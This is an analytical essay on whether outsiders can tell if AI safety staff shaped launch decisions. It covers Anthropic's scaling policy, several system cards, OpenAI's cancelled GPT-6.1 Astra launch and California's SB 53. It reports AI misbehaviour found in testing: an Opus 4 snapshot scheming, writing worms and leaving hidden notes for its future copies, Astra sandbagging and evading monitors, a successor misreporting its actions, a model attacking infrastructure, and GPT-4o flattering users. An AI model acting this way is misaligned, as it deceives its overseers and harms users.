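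The effect of the determination also depends on how one clause is read. Anthropic must commission an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed this threshold. A company that has met the threshold because of models it does not yet have could argue that no current model triggers the duty. It might commission a review anyway, as it has before, but the review would then be due more to whoever wanted it than to the rule.

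### The dispute over version 3.0

Critics of version 3.0 object most to the loss of the commitment to pause. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to hold a model back if it could not make the risks acceptable, whatever other companies did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, a researcher might have taken a job at Anthropic in 2024 because of the commitment to pause, which the company later dropped.

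In its defence, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also found the old rules unworkable. It could meet ASL-3 on its own at reasonable cost, but came to doubt that it could do the same for the higher levels, which it had left largely undefined. According to a RAND report it cited, protecting a model against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that compliance would be easy, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose.

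The new policy still includes some promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. But the company writes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Outsiders would have even less information, so these promises are much harder to use as evidence than the old rule was.

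In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, on balance favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company would not keep. GovAI values the greater transparency of the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting, and it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. It thinks that whether the new version is an improvement depends on how Anthropic applies it and how others react.

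Some defenders see an advantage in a risk report being unable to block a launch. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new policy at Anthropic, takes this view, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The argument is that staff will feel pressure to soften a frank sentence if they know it could stop a product, and that taking away the report's power to do so relieves some of that pressure. Mowshowitz replied that the report does feed into release decisions, so readers have to trust whatever other checks use it.

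The reports so far give this defence some support. After reading the 186-page August report, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi) that his initial scepticism had been wrong and that Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. He made this conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst. His conclusion carries extra weight because he is a critic of the policy.

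The exchange probably made launch decisions harder to attribute. The risk reports provide fuller evidence about findings, which were already the best documented of the four links, but the old commitment provided evidence about the later links, where outsiders have the least. The loss is smaller than it first appears, though, because the old rule would have helped only as long as Anthropic followed it. If executives had quietly adjusted each threshold to avoid a pause, outsiders would have wrongly attributed the resulting decisions to the rule.

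### A delay that no threshold required

The first large test of the new arrangement came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's latest frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said the classifiers against misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes the pause as a way to let safety measures keep up with development.

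Johnson's account does not link the delay to any capability threshold, and version 3.4 did not clearly require the delay. Since April, the policy has explicitly stated that Anthropic may pause in circumstances that its commitments do not cover. The delay is therefore a discretionary launch change, which the chief executive has publicly explained.

The explanation is fairly specific. A weakness in classifiers is the kind of problem safety staff find by testing, and a shortage of servers would be no reason to restrict employees' access until monitoring improved. But the announcement doesn't name the team that found the weakness or anyone who recommended waiting. Amodei may have acted on advice, or he may have set a higher standard himself and told staff to meet it. In the second case, the decision would have been the chief executive's, and safety staff would have carried it out.

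The delay also had a political purpose. Amodei announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that proposed legislation to slow the development of frontier AI and presented several voluntary steps by Anthropic as a demonstration of its principles. A delay makes that argument more persuasive. The delay also came weeks after the company had filed to sell shares to the public, when a reputation for caution might attract some investors and lost revenue might put off others. These motives don't rule out a real problem in the classifiers. The test results alone might have been enough to delay the model, the campaign for legislation alone might have been enough, or it might have taken both.

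The model's launch will provide some of the evidence. The safety explanation for the delay will be more credible if the model launches with classifiers that block attacks that succeeded in November, and much less credible if it launches on schedule with the same classifiers. Anthropic's next risk report is due by February 2027. If the report covers the restricted model, Anthropic will have to discuss how it decided to deploy that model internally. The dated test results and the internal messages from the days before the announcement would show whether someone on the safety staff asked for the delay before Amodei chose it.

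## System cards

A system card is a public document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic usually publishes one on the day it launches a model, so the card for the delayed model should be the next public evidence about why it was late. Because each card covers one launch, it is a more natural place than a periodic risk report to look for what safety staff changed.

### Contents, authors and timing

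In 2018 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a page or two on what a model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. OpenAI later adopted the name "system card" because the filters, monitoring and access rules around a model also affect how safe it is. Google still calls its documents model cards. Its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 2025, was six pages long, while Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 the same year was about 120.

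OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one of the longer cards, opens with a seven-point summary. It then covers how Astra handles harmful requests, how well it resists attempts to talk it out of its rules, whether it misbehaves without being asked to, and how well OpenAI can monitor its reasoning. After that, it describes the tests for the dangerous abilities in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the safeguards against them. In one test, staff had Astra attack a widely used web browser without expert advice. Astra produced a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections after 29 hours, and adapted it to the official release in another 12.

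OpenAI also included unfavourable results. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, the model did so well enough that OpenAI concluded it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the outside organizations that tested Astra, found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, but noted that it had had little time and had not completed some of its tests. Cards like this one very thoroughly document the first of the four links between a finding and a launch change.

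Technical teams and outside testers supply the results, and a smaller group turns them into a public document. At OpenAI, David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team and resigned in the autumn of 2026, did much of that work. So safety staff have a large part in writing the cards, but the company publishes them and gives its own account of the launch decision.

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. Its safeguards section summarizes an internal Safeguards Report that informed the decision to launch. Outsiders therefore see only a summary published after the decision, while the report itself remains inside the company. A card can also change after publication, and by the end of September OpenAI had added six entries to the Astra card's change log.

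### What four cards reveal about the decision

To help readers attribute a launch decision, a system card would need to identify who made it, what safety staff recommended, who disagreed, and how the released model differed from the one staff tested.

In one sentence of the Astra card, OpenAI writes that the internal report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. This suggests that the group also found them sufficient, but the sentence would still be true if the group had asked for something more and leadership had decided it wasn't needed. OpenAI gives no date for the recommendation and mentions no conditions. Its shorter *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, does not mention that the group or leadership took part.

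Google was more direct about who decided to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the model's card, it reported that the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body at Google DeepMind, reviewed the results and made the release decision, but it gave much less detail about how the council reached it.

| Card | Who decided | Recommendation | Disagreement | Difference between tested and released versions |
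|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, for the level of safeguards | An outside tester advised against deploying an early version | Two internal teams challenged each other's analyses; the points at issue are not given | A serious flaw in the early version, which Anthropic says it largely fixed |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic, with no body named for the decision to restrict access | None given | None given | The worst incidents came from earlier versions |
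| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI leadership | Safety Advisory Group, apparently in favour | None in the account of the decision | Some outside tests used a pre-release version; its differences are not listed |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, April 2025 | Responsibility and Safety Council | None given | None given | None given |

A gap in the fourth column does not show that everyone agreed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company mentions internal disagreement in 5% of the cards for launches where it occurred, and never where it did not. A card that doesn't mention disagreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 for disagreement, so an outsider who had put the probability of disagreement at 50% would lower it to 49% after reading the card.

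### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

The clearest recommendation in any of these cards came from Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests AI models for deception. After examining an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 (a copy saved partway through development), Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, either internally or externally, because it schemed and deceived at such high rates. Among other things, the snapshot had tried to write self-propagating worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

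The card therefore includes the first two links, which is rare. They are Apollo's finding and the advice Apollo based on it, which called for a specific action.

The third link is missing. Anthropic explained that the snapshot was far too willing to obey harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Anthropic said it had since largely fixed the problem, which it traced partly to training examples it had left out by accident. But its own staff were testing the same snapshots and had seen the same weakness. They may have put the examples back because of Apollo's warning, or they may have been doing so already when the warning arrived. The dated messages between Apollo and Anthropic would probably settle this quickly.

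The fourth link also depends on inference. Anthropic did not launch the snapshot that Apollo had warned about, but developers make many snapshots of a model and release only the last. To show that the advice changed the launch, an investigator would need evidence that Anthropic had planned to release that snapshot, or that it added training or time because of Apollo's findings. The card contains no such plan. If the advice did change the launch, the credit would go to Apollo, an outside tester, though safety staff would have earned a share if they had pressed for the test or for acting on its results.

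The same card has something closer to a decision record on how much protection the model needed. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team assessed the model's dangerous abilities, and the company's Alignment Stress Testing team criticized the assessment. Both sent their work to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who made the decision. Because the first results were hard to interpret, the teams went through several rounds of argument instead of the usual one. This is good evidence that internal critics had a chance to influence the decision. But Anthropic did not publish what either team argued at the start, so readers cannot tell whether the critics changed the result or ended up agreeing with it.

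Anthropic also risked relatively little by publishing Apollo's advice. By launch day, Anthropic could describe the problem as largely solved, so the warning served as evidence that its testing worked. A company would find it much harder to publish advice against releasing the version it was about to sell.

### A card for a model that Anthropic held back

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to make generally available. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to a limited set of partners so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important systems before attackers found them.

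Here the finding and the outcome are both clear, and Anthropic connected them by citing the model's large increase in abilities as its reason for restricting access. It also wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. That statement is unusually helpful because it shows that somebody chose to restrict access, whereas an outsider would first assume that the policy required it.

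The system card does not show whose judgment led to the narrow release. It contains no recommendation from safety staff and no earlier launch plan that would show whether general release was ever planned or when it was dropped. The executives could have reached the same view from the test results without advice. They may also have had commercial reasons, since a large model is expensive to run and a company short of chips might prefer a few well-paying partners to millions of subscribers. Having a model considered too powerful to sell may also have helped Anthropic's reputation. A chip shortage could explain much of the narrow release, but not why the partners' work was defensive.

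A smaller episode in the same card is easier to attribute. Anthropic was worried enough about the model to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour review of its behaviour before opening an early version to wide internal use. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. Allowing wide internal use is also a launch decision, and concern about safety almost certainly caused this delay, because lawyers, marketers and chip suppliers would have had little reason to hold up internal use for a day of testing for misbehaviour. It is unclear from the card whether the concern began with a researcher or an executive.

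### Astra's delay and a launch that left no card

OpenAI reported several changes in the weeks before it launched GPT-6 Astra. After the Hugging Face breach in July, it paused some training, including some for Astra, for two weeks while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It then delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it built and tested protections against cyberattacks. At launch, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

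These changes had two possible triggers that overlapped in time, the breach and the finding that Astra might reach the Critical level, so the length of the delay is nearly useless for attribution. The safeguards are more informative. OpenAI extended to customers a monitoring system modelled on its internal one and said this took significant computing power, so a shortage of computing power cannot explain the decision. It also wrote that using Astra internally had shaped the safeguards for the public launch. This is decent evidence for the fourth link, although OpenAI does not credit any team with the idea.

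Throughout its account of the Astra delay, OpenAI credits the decision to "we." In August, after the disputed reports about OpenAI's preparedness team, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow Astra down. The article added that the order of events did not prove a connection between the reorganization and the slowdown. The Astra system card later identified the bodies involved in approving the launch, which was a separate decision from delaying it.

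OpenAI was more forthcoming about a launch it cancelled. At the end of September, it dropped the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company confirmed internal tests had raised concerns about whether the model stayed within its authorized limits and reported its actions accurately. According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations of these abilities.

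This is one of the better public cases of safety testing appearing to influence a launch decision. There was a launch plan, a specific finding and a cancellation, and the head of safety gave the reason. Poor product quality remains a serious alternative explanation, because customers don't want a model that misreports what it has done. Another is the wish to avoid embarrassment, since a second incident like the Hugging Face breach would have been very damaging. It is also unclear whether Jain recommended the cancellation or explained a decision others had made.

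None of this evidence came from a system card. The recent entries on *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's web page for system cards, include one for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, but none for GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies write cards for models they release, so there is usually no card if safety staff stop a launch altogether. Anyone who counted launch changes in system cards would miss these cases, where safety staff had the most influence. Claude Mythos Preview got a card because Anthropic released it to a few customers.

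### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

OpenAI's frankest account of overruling a warning also appeared outside its system cards. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger, doubts and rash plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and on 2 May it published a long explanation of how it had come to release it.

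The update had done well in the standard tests, and the users who tried it early seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, but some of the expert testers who tried the model before launch had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI said it had to choose between these impressions and the favourable test results and user feedback. It relied on the latter, and later described this as "the wrong call".

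An outsider learns more about the decision from this account than from any of the four cards. The testers' concern reached the people deciding, who weighed it against named alternatives and went ahead with the launch unchanged. The account therefore documents a case in which testers lacked influence. It is fairly credible because it reflects poorly on OpenAI, although preferring data to a hunch is less embarrassing to admit than many other mistakes. The account leaves out who the testers were (they may not have been safety staff), when they spoke up, and whether any of them asked for a delay.

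OpenAI also promised to consider blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when its metrics looked good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. The testers who were overruled in April may have influenced later launches through these changes, though the public outcry could have led to the same changes without the testers.

Incentives mostly explain why companies seldom publish this kind of account after an ordinary launch. After a failure, the public already knows that something went wrong, so the company has to show that it understands the cause, and "we had a warning and misjudged it" is more reassuring than "nobody noticed". After an uneventful launch, nobody is asking for an explanation. Admitting that testers had objected would alarm customers, and a plaintiff's lawyer would quote the admission if the model later caused harm. The testers may not want their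 objections published either, once events have made them look overcautious.

Like court files, these accounts overrepresent failures. The public hears about warnings that came true after a company ignored them, but rarely about warnings it heeded or ignored without consequence. Outsiders also can't tell how often OpenAI's testers raise such doubts, so they can't easily judge how unreasonable it was to launch despite the doubts raised in April.

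### Missing and late cards

When a company releases a model without a system card, even the findings are missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the most capable models in the world, on 25 March 2025 without one. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. Critics complained that it contained too little to judge whether Google had kept its safety commitments. In August, about sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments.

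OpenAI has also launched models without a system card. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the card in August. It launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, and a spokesperson said the model was not a frontier model and would not get one.

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, but the system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Pro versions appear to use the same underlying model with more computing power, running several lines of reasoning and combining or choosing among the results. OpenAI had given roughly this explanation for earlier Pro models. When it released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the o3 card because the two shared a model. For GPT-5, it wrote that results for the ordinary reasoning version were a strong proxy for the Pro version, so it had not repeated most of the safety tests.

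The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI recognized a limit to it. It ran biological tests on the Pro version of GPT-5 because the extra computing power could raise scores and the ordinary version was already near the High threshold. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to the missing card for o3-pro on similar grounds. He argued that system cards exist because the model isn't the only thing that matters, and that a company that decides to skip the full assessment should say so and explain why.

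A missing card is weak evidence that a company skipped its tests. Google said it had done them, and OpenAI may have tested GPT-5.4 Pro privately. The bigger problem for attribution is that, without a public description of the model and its safeguards on release day, an outsider cannot tell whether a filter that exists in May was there in March. The writers of a late card have also seen how the public reacted to the model, so they might describe a safeguard added after complaints as a deliberate precaution.

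In all these cases the company avoided publishing a system card by classifying the release as experimental, as less than frontier, or as a version of a model that already had a card. Safety staff may have agreed with the classification or objected to it. Such a dispute could matter more than any test result, but it would normally not become public. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also made some of these classifications a legal question.

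### Robinson's resignation

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He announced his resignation on 3 October 2026 in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

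Robinson argued that OpenAI relies on releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear, and that this has become too dangerous as the systems grow more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, summarizes the lesson as layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. But he wrote that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it fails to take the care he believes is needed.

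OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", The Express Tribune reported. A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models, according to Constantin.

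Robinson and OpenAI were mostly talking about different things. Robinson's complaint is about the general level of care, which his position makes him well placed to judge. OpenAI answered with particular actions, and it had a recent example because it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier. But a company can hold back one model because of a bad test result and still rush its other launches.

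The quoted passages would be of little use to someone investigating a particular launch, because they don't identify any of the 12 launches, any recommendation that executives rejected, or any safeguard that they dropped. Constantin's example is OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, which was a containment failure before any launch. It would be wrong to cite the essay as evidence that safety staff had no influence on, say, GPT-5. Robinson's team might have improved all 12 launches even if he was still convinced that each was too hasty.

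If Robinson's essay is right that speed dominates, an outsider should start with a lower probability that safety advice caused any given delay, and ask for better evidence before believing it did. How much lower depends on how far one trusts a single witness who has just left in protest but knows the subject much better than almost anyone else willing to talk. Robinson could also give more direct evidence, since he presumably remembers which of the 12 safety reports described a launch that changed because of what his colleagues found.

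### Are the cards written to justify the launch?

A system card is largely an argument for a decision the company has already made. Companies publish cards with the models they have chosen to release, so the conclusion is always that the model is fit for release. That conclusion would be the same whether safety staff had shaped the launch, approved it without comment or lost every argument, so it is almost no evidence that they influenced the decision.

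The Astra summary also shows how a summary can be selective without containing a false statement. Most of its seven points are improvements over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is natural for a launch announcement, but the previous model may be a low standard. In a simulated version of the test behind the Hugging Face breach, with its usual safeguards removed, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs.

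Even so, the objection doesn't fit everything in the cards. One of the seven points is that OpenAI can monitor Astra less well than its predecessor, which a writer interested only in justifying the launch would have left out or buried. Anthropic also had no obvious need to print Apollo's advice in full. These passages suggest that people who care about accuracy have some control over the text, but they are weaker evidence that those people influence the launch.

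Defenders of the cards also reply that a public, dated claim can later be proved wrong, which gives the company a reason to be careful and critics something definite to check. The Astra card's change log offers some support for this. OpenAI had reported that Astra made no attempts in the simulated Hugging Face test. On 9 September it added an explanation of how that test related to Astra's training, and a warning that observing no failures there does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. On 22 September it corrected results from a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. The log does not record whether outsiders or OpenAI's own staff prompted these revisions.

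Outsiders can check a system card's claims about a model much more easily than its claims about a decision. Thousands of people can use Astra and find out whether it resists manipulation as well as OpenAI reported, but nobody outside the company can repeat the Safety Advisory Group's meeting. The sentence about the group's recommendation is also so general that even a member of the group might have no specific claim to dispute.

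A more specific sentence would be easier to contradict. If OpenAI had written that the group met on a certain day, asked for monitoring of customers' use as a condition of launch, and got it, everyone at the meeting would know whether that was true. Some of them will eventually leave the company, as Robinson did, and some may testify in court, as Murati did. Because any of them could expose a false account, outsiders would have more reason to believe a specific one.

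## California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large AI developers to publish some of what goes into a system card and allows the state to fine them for misleading statements about how they manage severe risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law leaves launch decisions to the companies, whereas SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

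### Which developers and launches it covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties that matter for attribution apply only to large developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

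The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A dispute over a chatbot's flattery, like the one before OpenAI's GPT-4o update, would normally fall outside this definition.

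SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, so a company can't avoid the disclosure duties just by calling a public release experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The definition excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it. A new version of an existing model needs its own disclosures only if the developer has "substantially modified" it, and each large developer explains in its framework how it decides that. The company therefore still largely decides whether a Pro version needs its own system card.

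### What companies disclose and who receives it

| Disclosure | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Reviewed at least once a year; material changes published within 30 days, with a justification | The public |
| Transparency report | Before or at deployment | The public |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the state in writing | California's Office of Emergency Services, confidentially |
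| Critical safety incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services, confidentially |

Under SB 53, a large developer's safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework", must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, outside testing and security. Two of them concern decisions directly: reviewing "assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company, and "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The company chooses the practices, so either an advisory group that leadership can overrule or a committee with a veto would satisfy the law.

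A company has to follow the framework it publishes. If it commits in that framework to having a safety board review every new frontier model, skipping the review breaks the law. Murati testified about an attempt to skip such a review for GPT-4 Turbo, when only internal procedure required it. The duty lets outsiders assume somewhat more safely that a promised review took place, though the review may not have changed anything.

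Companies can still change their own rules shortly before a launch. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Had SB 53 applied, Anthropic would have had 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so it could have explained the change about three weeks after the release.

The state receives a confidential summary of each assessment of the risks from wide internal use, which the public seldom hears about. The company doesn't have to say who approved that use or whether anyone wanted to delay it. Only officials who need the information may see the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

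Incident reports could help an investigator establish when a company knew about a problem, but many of the discoveries that might delay a launch would not qualify as reportable incidents. Three of the four reportable kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized totals, so outsiders won't be able to match a report to a launch.

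### A compliant report on an invented launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March with no special limits on cybersecurity work. Its safety team finds that the model can break into well-defended networks. The team recommends adding a filter and waiting a month. One member objects in writing that the filter is too weak. The executives consider releasing the model only to a few partners, decide against it, add the filter and launch on 15 March.

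A transparency report that fully complied with SB 53 would include the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It would also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the company took to follow its framework. The filter would probably appear among those steps.

The company could leave out the original date, the recommendation to wait, and the names and roles of the people who made or rejected it. It could also leave out the written objection and the fact that the executives had considered a release to partners only.

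Now suppose the product team had been planning the filter for a year, and the model was two weeks late because the company was short of chips. The company could publish exactly the same report. If it would do so in either case, the report's likelihood ratio is 1, so it gives readers no evidence about whether safety staff changed the launch.

Under SB 53, a large developer can no longer release a new frontier model and publish the safety results weeks later, as some companies had done. Otherwise, the law mostly makes existing practice mandatory. A developer can comply by including the required information in a system card, and Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed.

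### The clauses that lawmakers dropped

An earlier version of the bill came much closer to requiring evidence about launch decisions. The July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), contains a clause requiring transparency reports to explain why the developer decided to deploy, how it reached that decision, and the limitations of the assessments it used. The clause originally covered only deployments that would pose a catastrophic risk. The committee's amendments removed that condition, so the clause would have applied to every launch that needed a report.

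A company describing the process honestly would probably have had to identify which bodies gave advice and which one decided, but it could have left out dissent and rejected alternatives. The clause let a developer reuse an earlier answer if the rationale had not materially changed, which would have encouraged standard wording. Even so, former employees could have contradicted a false account.

Two other amendments from July would have helped with attribution. One would have required developers to publish the actions they would take if a model reached each threshold, which would have made more thresholds binding. The other would have required them to report to the attorney general when a model first reached one. An investigator could then have compared the launch with a dated finding and the developer's public promise about how it would respond.

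Supporters of the bill based its clause about decisions on a report from a working group that Newsom set up after his veto. The group argued that access to the safety cases behind risk assessments clarifies how developers justify their decisions. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, replied that such detailed transparency reports could expose business strategy and show attackers where a model was weak. The enacted law requires summaries and omits the clause.

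The committee's July amendments would also have required large developers, from 1 January 2030, to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and identified any passages in the protocol that were too unclear to judge compliance. The developer would have had to give the auditor all the documents it had produced under the law and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment.

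The committee compared relying on companies to assess themselves to letting students grade their own exams. It also cited the working group's view that independent examination of energy companies' internal research could have reduced the damage from climate change. The main worry was a shortage of qualified auditors. Commenters on the working group's draft had pointed to an immature market, a lack of standards and difficulty getting access to models. The committee chose 2030 to give the auditing market time to develop, and argued that governments should help create one when ordinary demand does not.

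By September, lawmakers had removed the audit clause. The committee's second analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), lists audits first among the provisions cut or narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The committee did not identify who had objected to audits or why. In the letter it reprinted, three business groups complained about trade secrets, reporting deadlines and a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. The removal of the audit clause is therefore hard to attribute for the same reason a launch is, because the record shows the change without the recommendation behind it.

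The audits would have given the public limited information about launches. The company would have kept the auditor's full report, and the attorney general would have received a high-level summary exempt from public records requests. An auditor could have confirmed that a required review happened before a launch, but would not have had to say whether the review changed the launch.

### Redactions and misleading statements

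Companies may redact the documents they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A court or the attorney general might later obtain it.

SB 53's duty to keep information covers only what a company redacted from a document. A transparency report need not mention recommendations or dissent, so the duty may not cover them. SB 53 also does not specifically require a company to keep the emails, meeting notes and draft launch plans that make up the rest of the decision record.

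The ban on misleading statements is more promising. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It could cover a blog post or an interview, because it is not limited to the documents the law requires.

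Suppose a company announces that it delayed a model because its safety review found the safeguards against biological weapons too weak. That is a statement about managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could seek a penalty if internal messages showed that the only problem was a shortage of chips. The ban might also cover half-truths, such as the sentence in the GPT-6 Astra card that mentions the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation without giving its content. If the group had recommended against launching, a court might well find that sentence misleading, which is a modest reason to believe that the group did not.

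The invented example of the late model shows how much the ban could matter. In that example, the company had an 80% chance of publicly crediting safety if safety staff had caused the delay and a 60% chance if they had not, so the statement had a likelihood ratio of only 1.33. Suppose the threat of a penalty cuts the 60% to 20%. Lawyers would probably become more cautious about true statements too, so suppose the 80% falls to 50%. The ratio is then 2.5, and an outsider who initially saw a 30% chance that safety staff caused the delay would raise it to 52% after the statement, instead of 36%.

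The ban makes a company's statements more credible only when they are specific. "We take safety seriously" is nearly impossible to prove false, and "we delayed the launch to strengthen our safeguards" can be true no matter who proposed the delay. The ban gives readers some reason to believe Amodei's statement that Anthropic's classifiers were not yet good enough, provided the misuse could be catastrophic. It doesn't support the claim that safety staff asked for the six-week delay, because he did not say that they had.

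The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and far less for OpenAI or Google. Only large developers face the penalty, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The risk of damaging their reputation or having to hand over internal messages probably deters companies more than the fine does.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

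The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman described as the company's first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. OpenAI read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

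The watchdog could publicize its allegation and send it to the state, but could not sue for the penalty. No public SB 53 case over the model appears to have followed. The dispute depended on whether the framework was clear enough for anyone to judge compliance, which is one of the two questions the abandoned audits would have examined. For attribution, it would be useful to know who at OpenAI chose the narrower reading, and whether they did so before or after the launch date was set.

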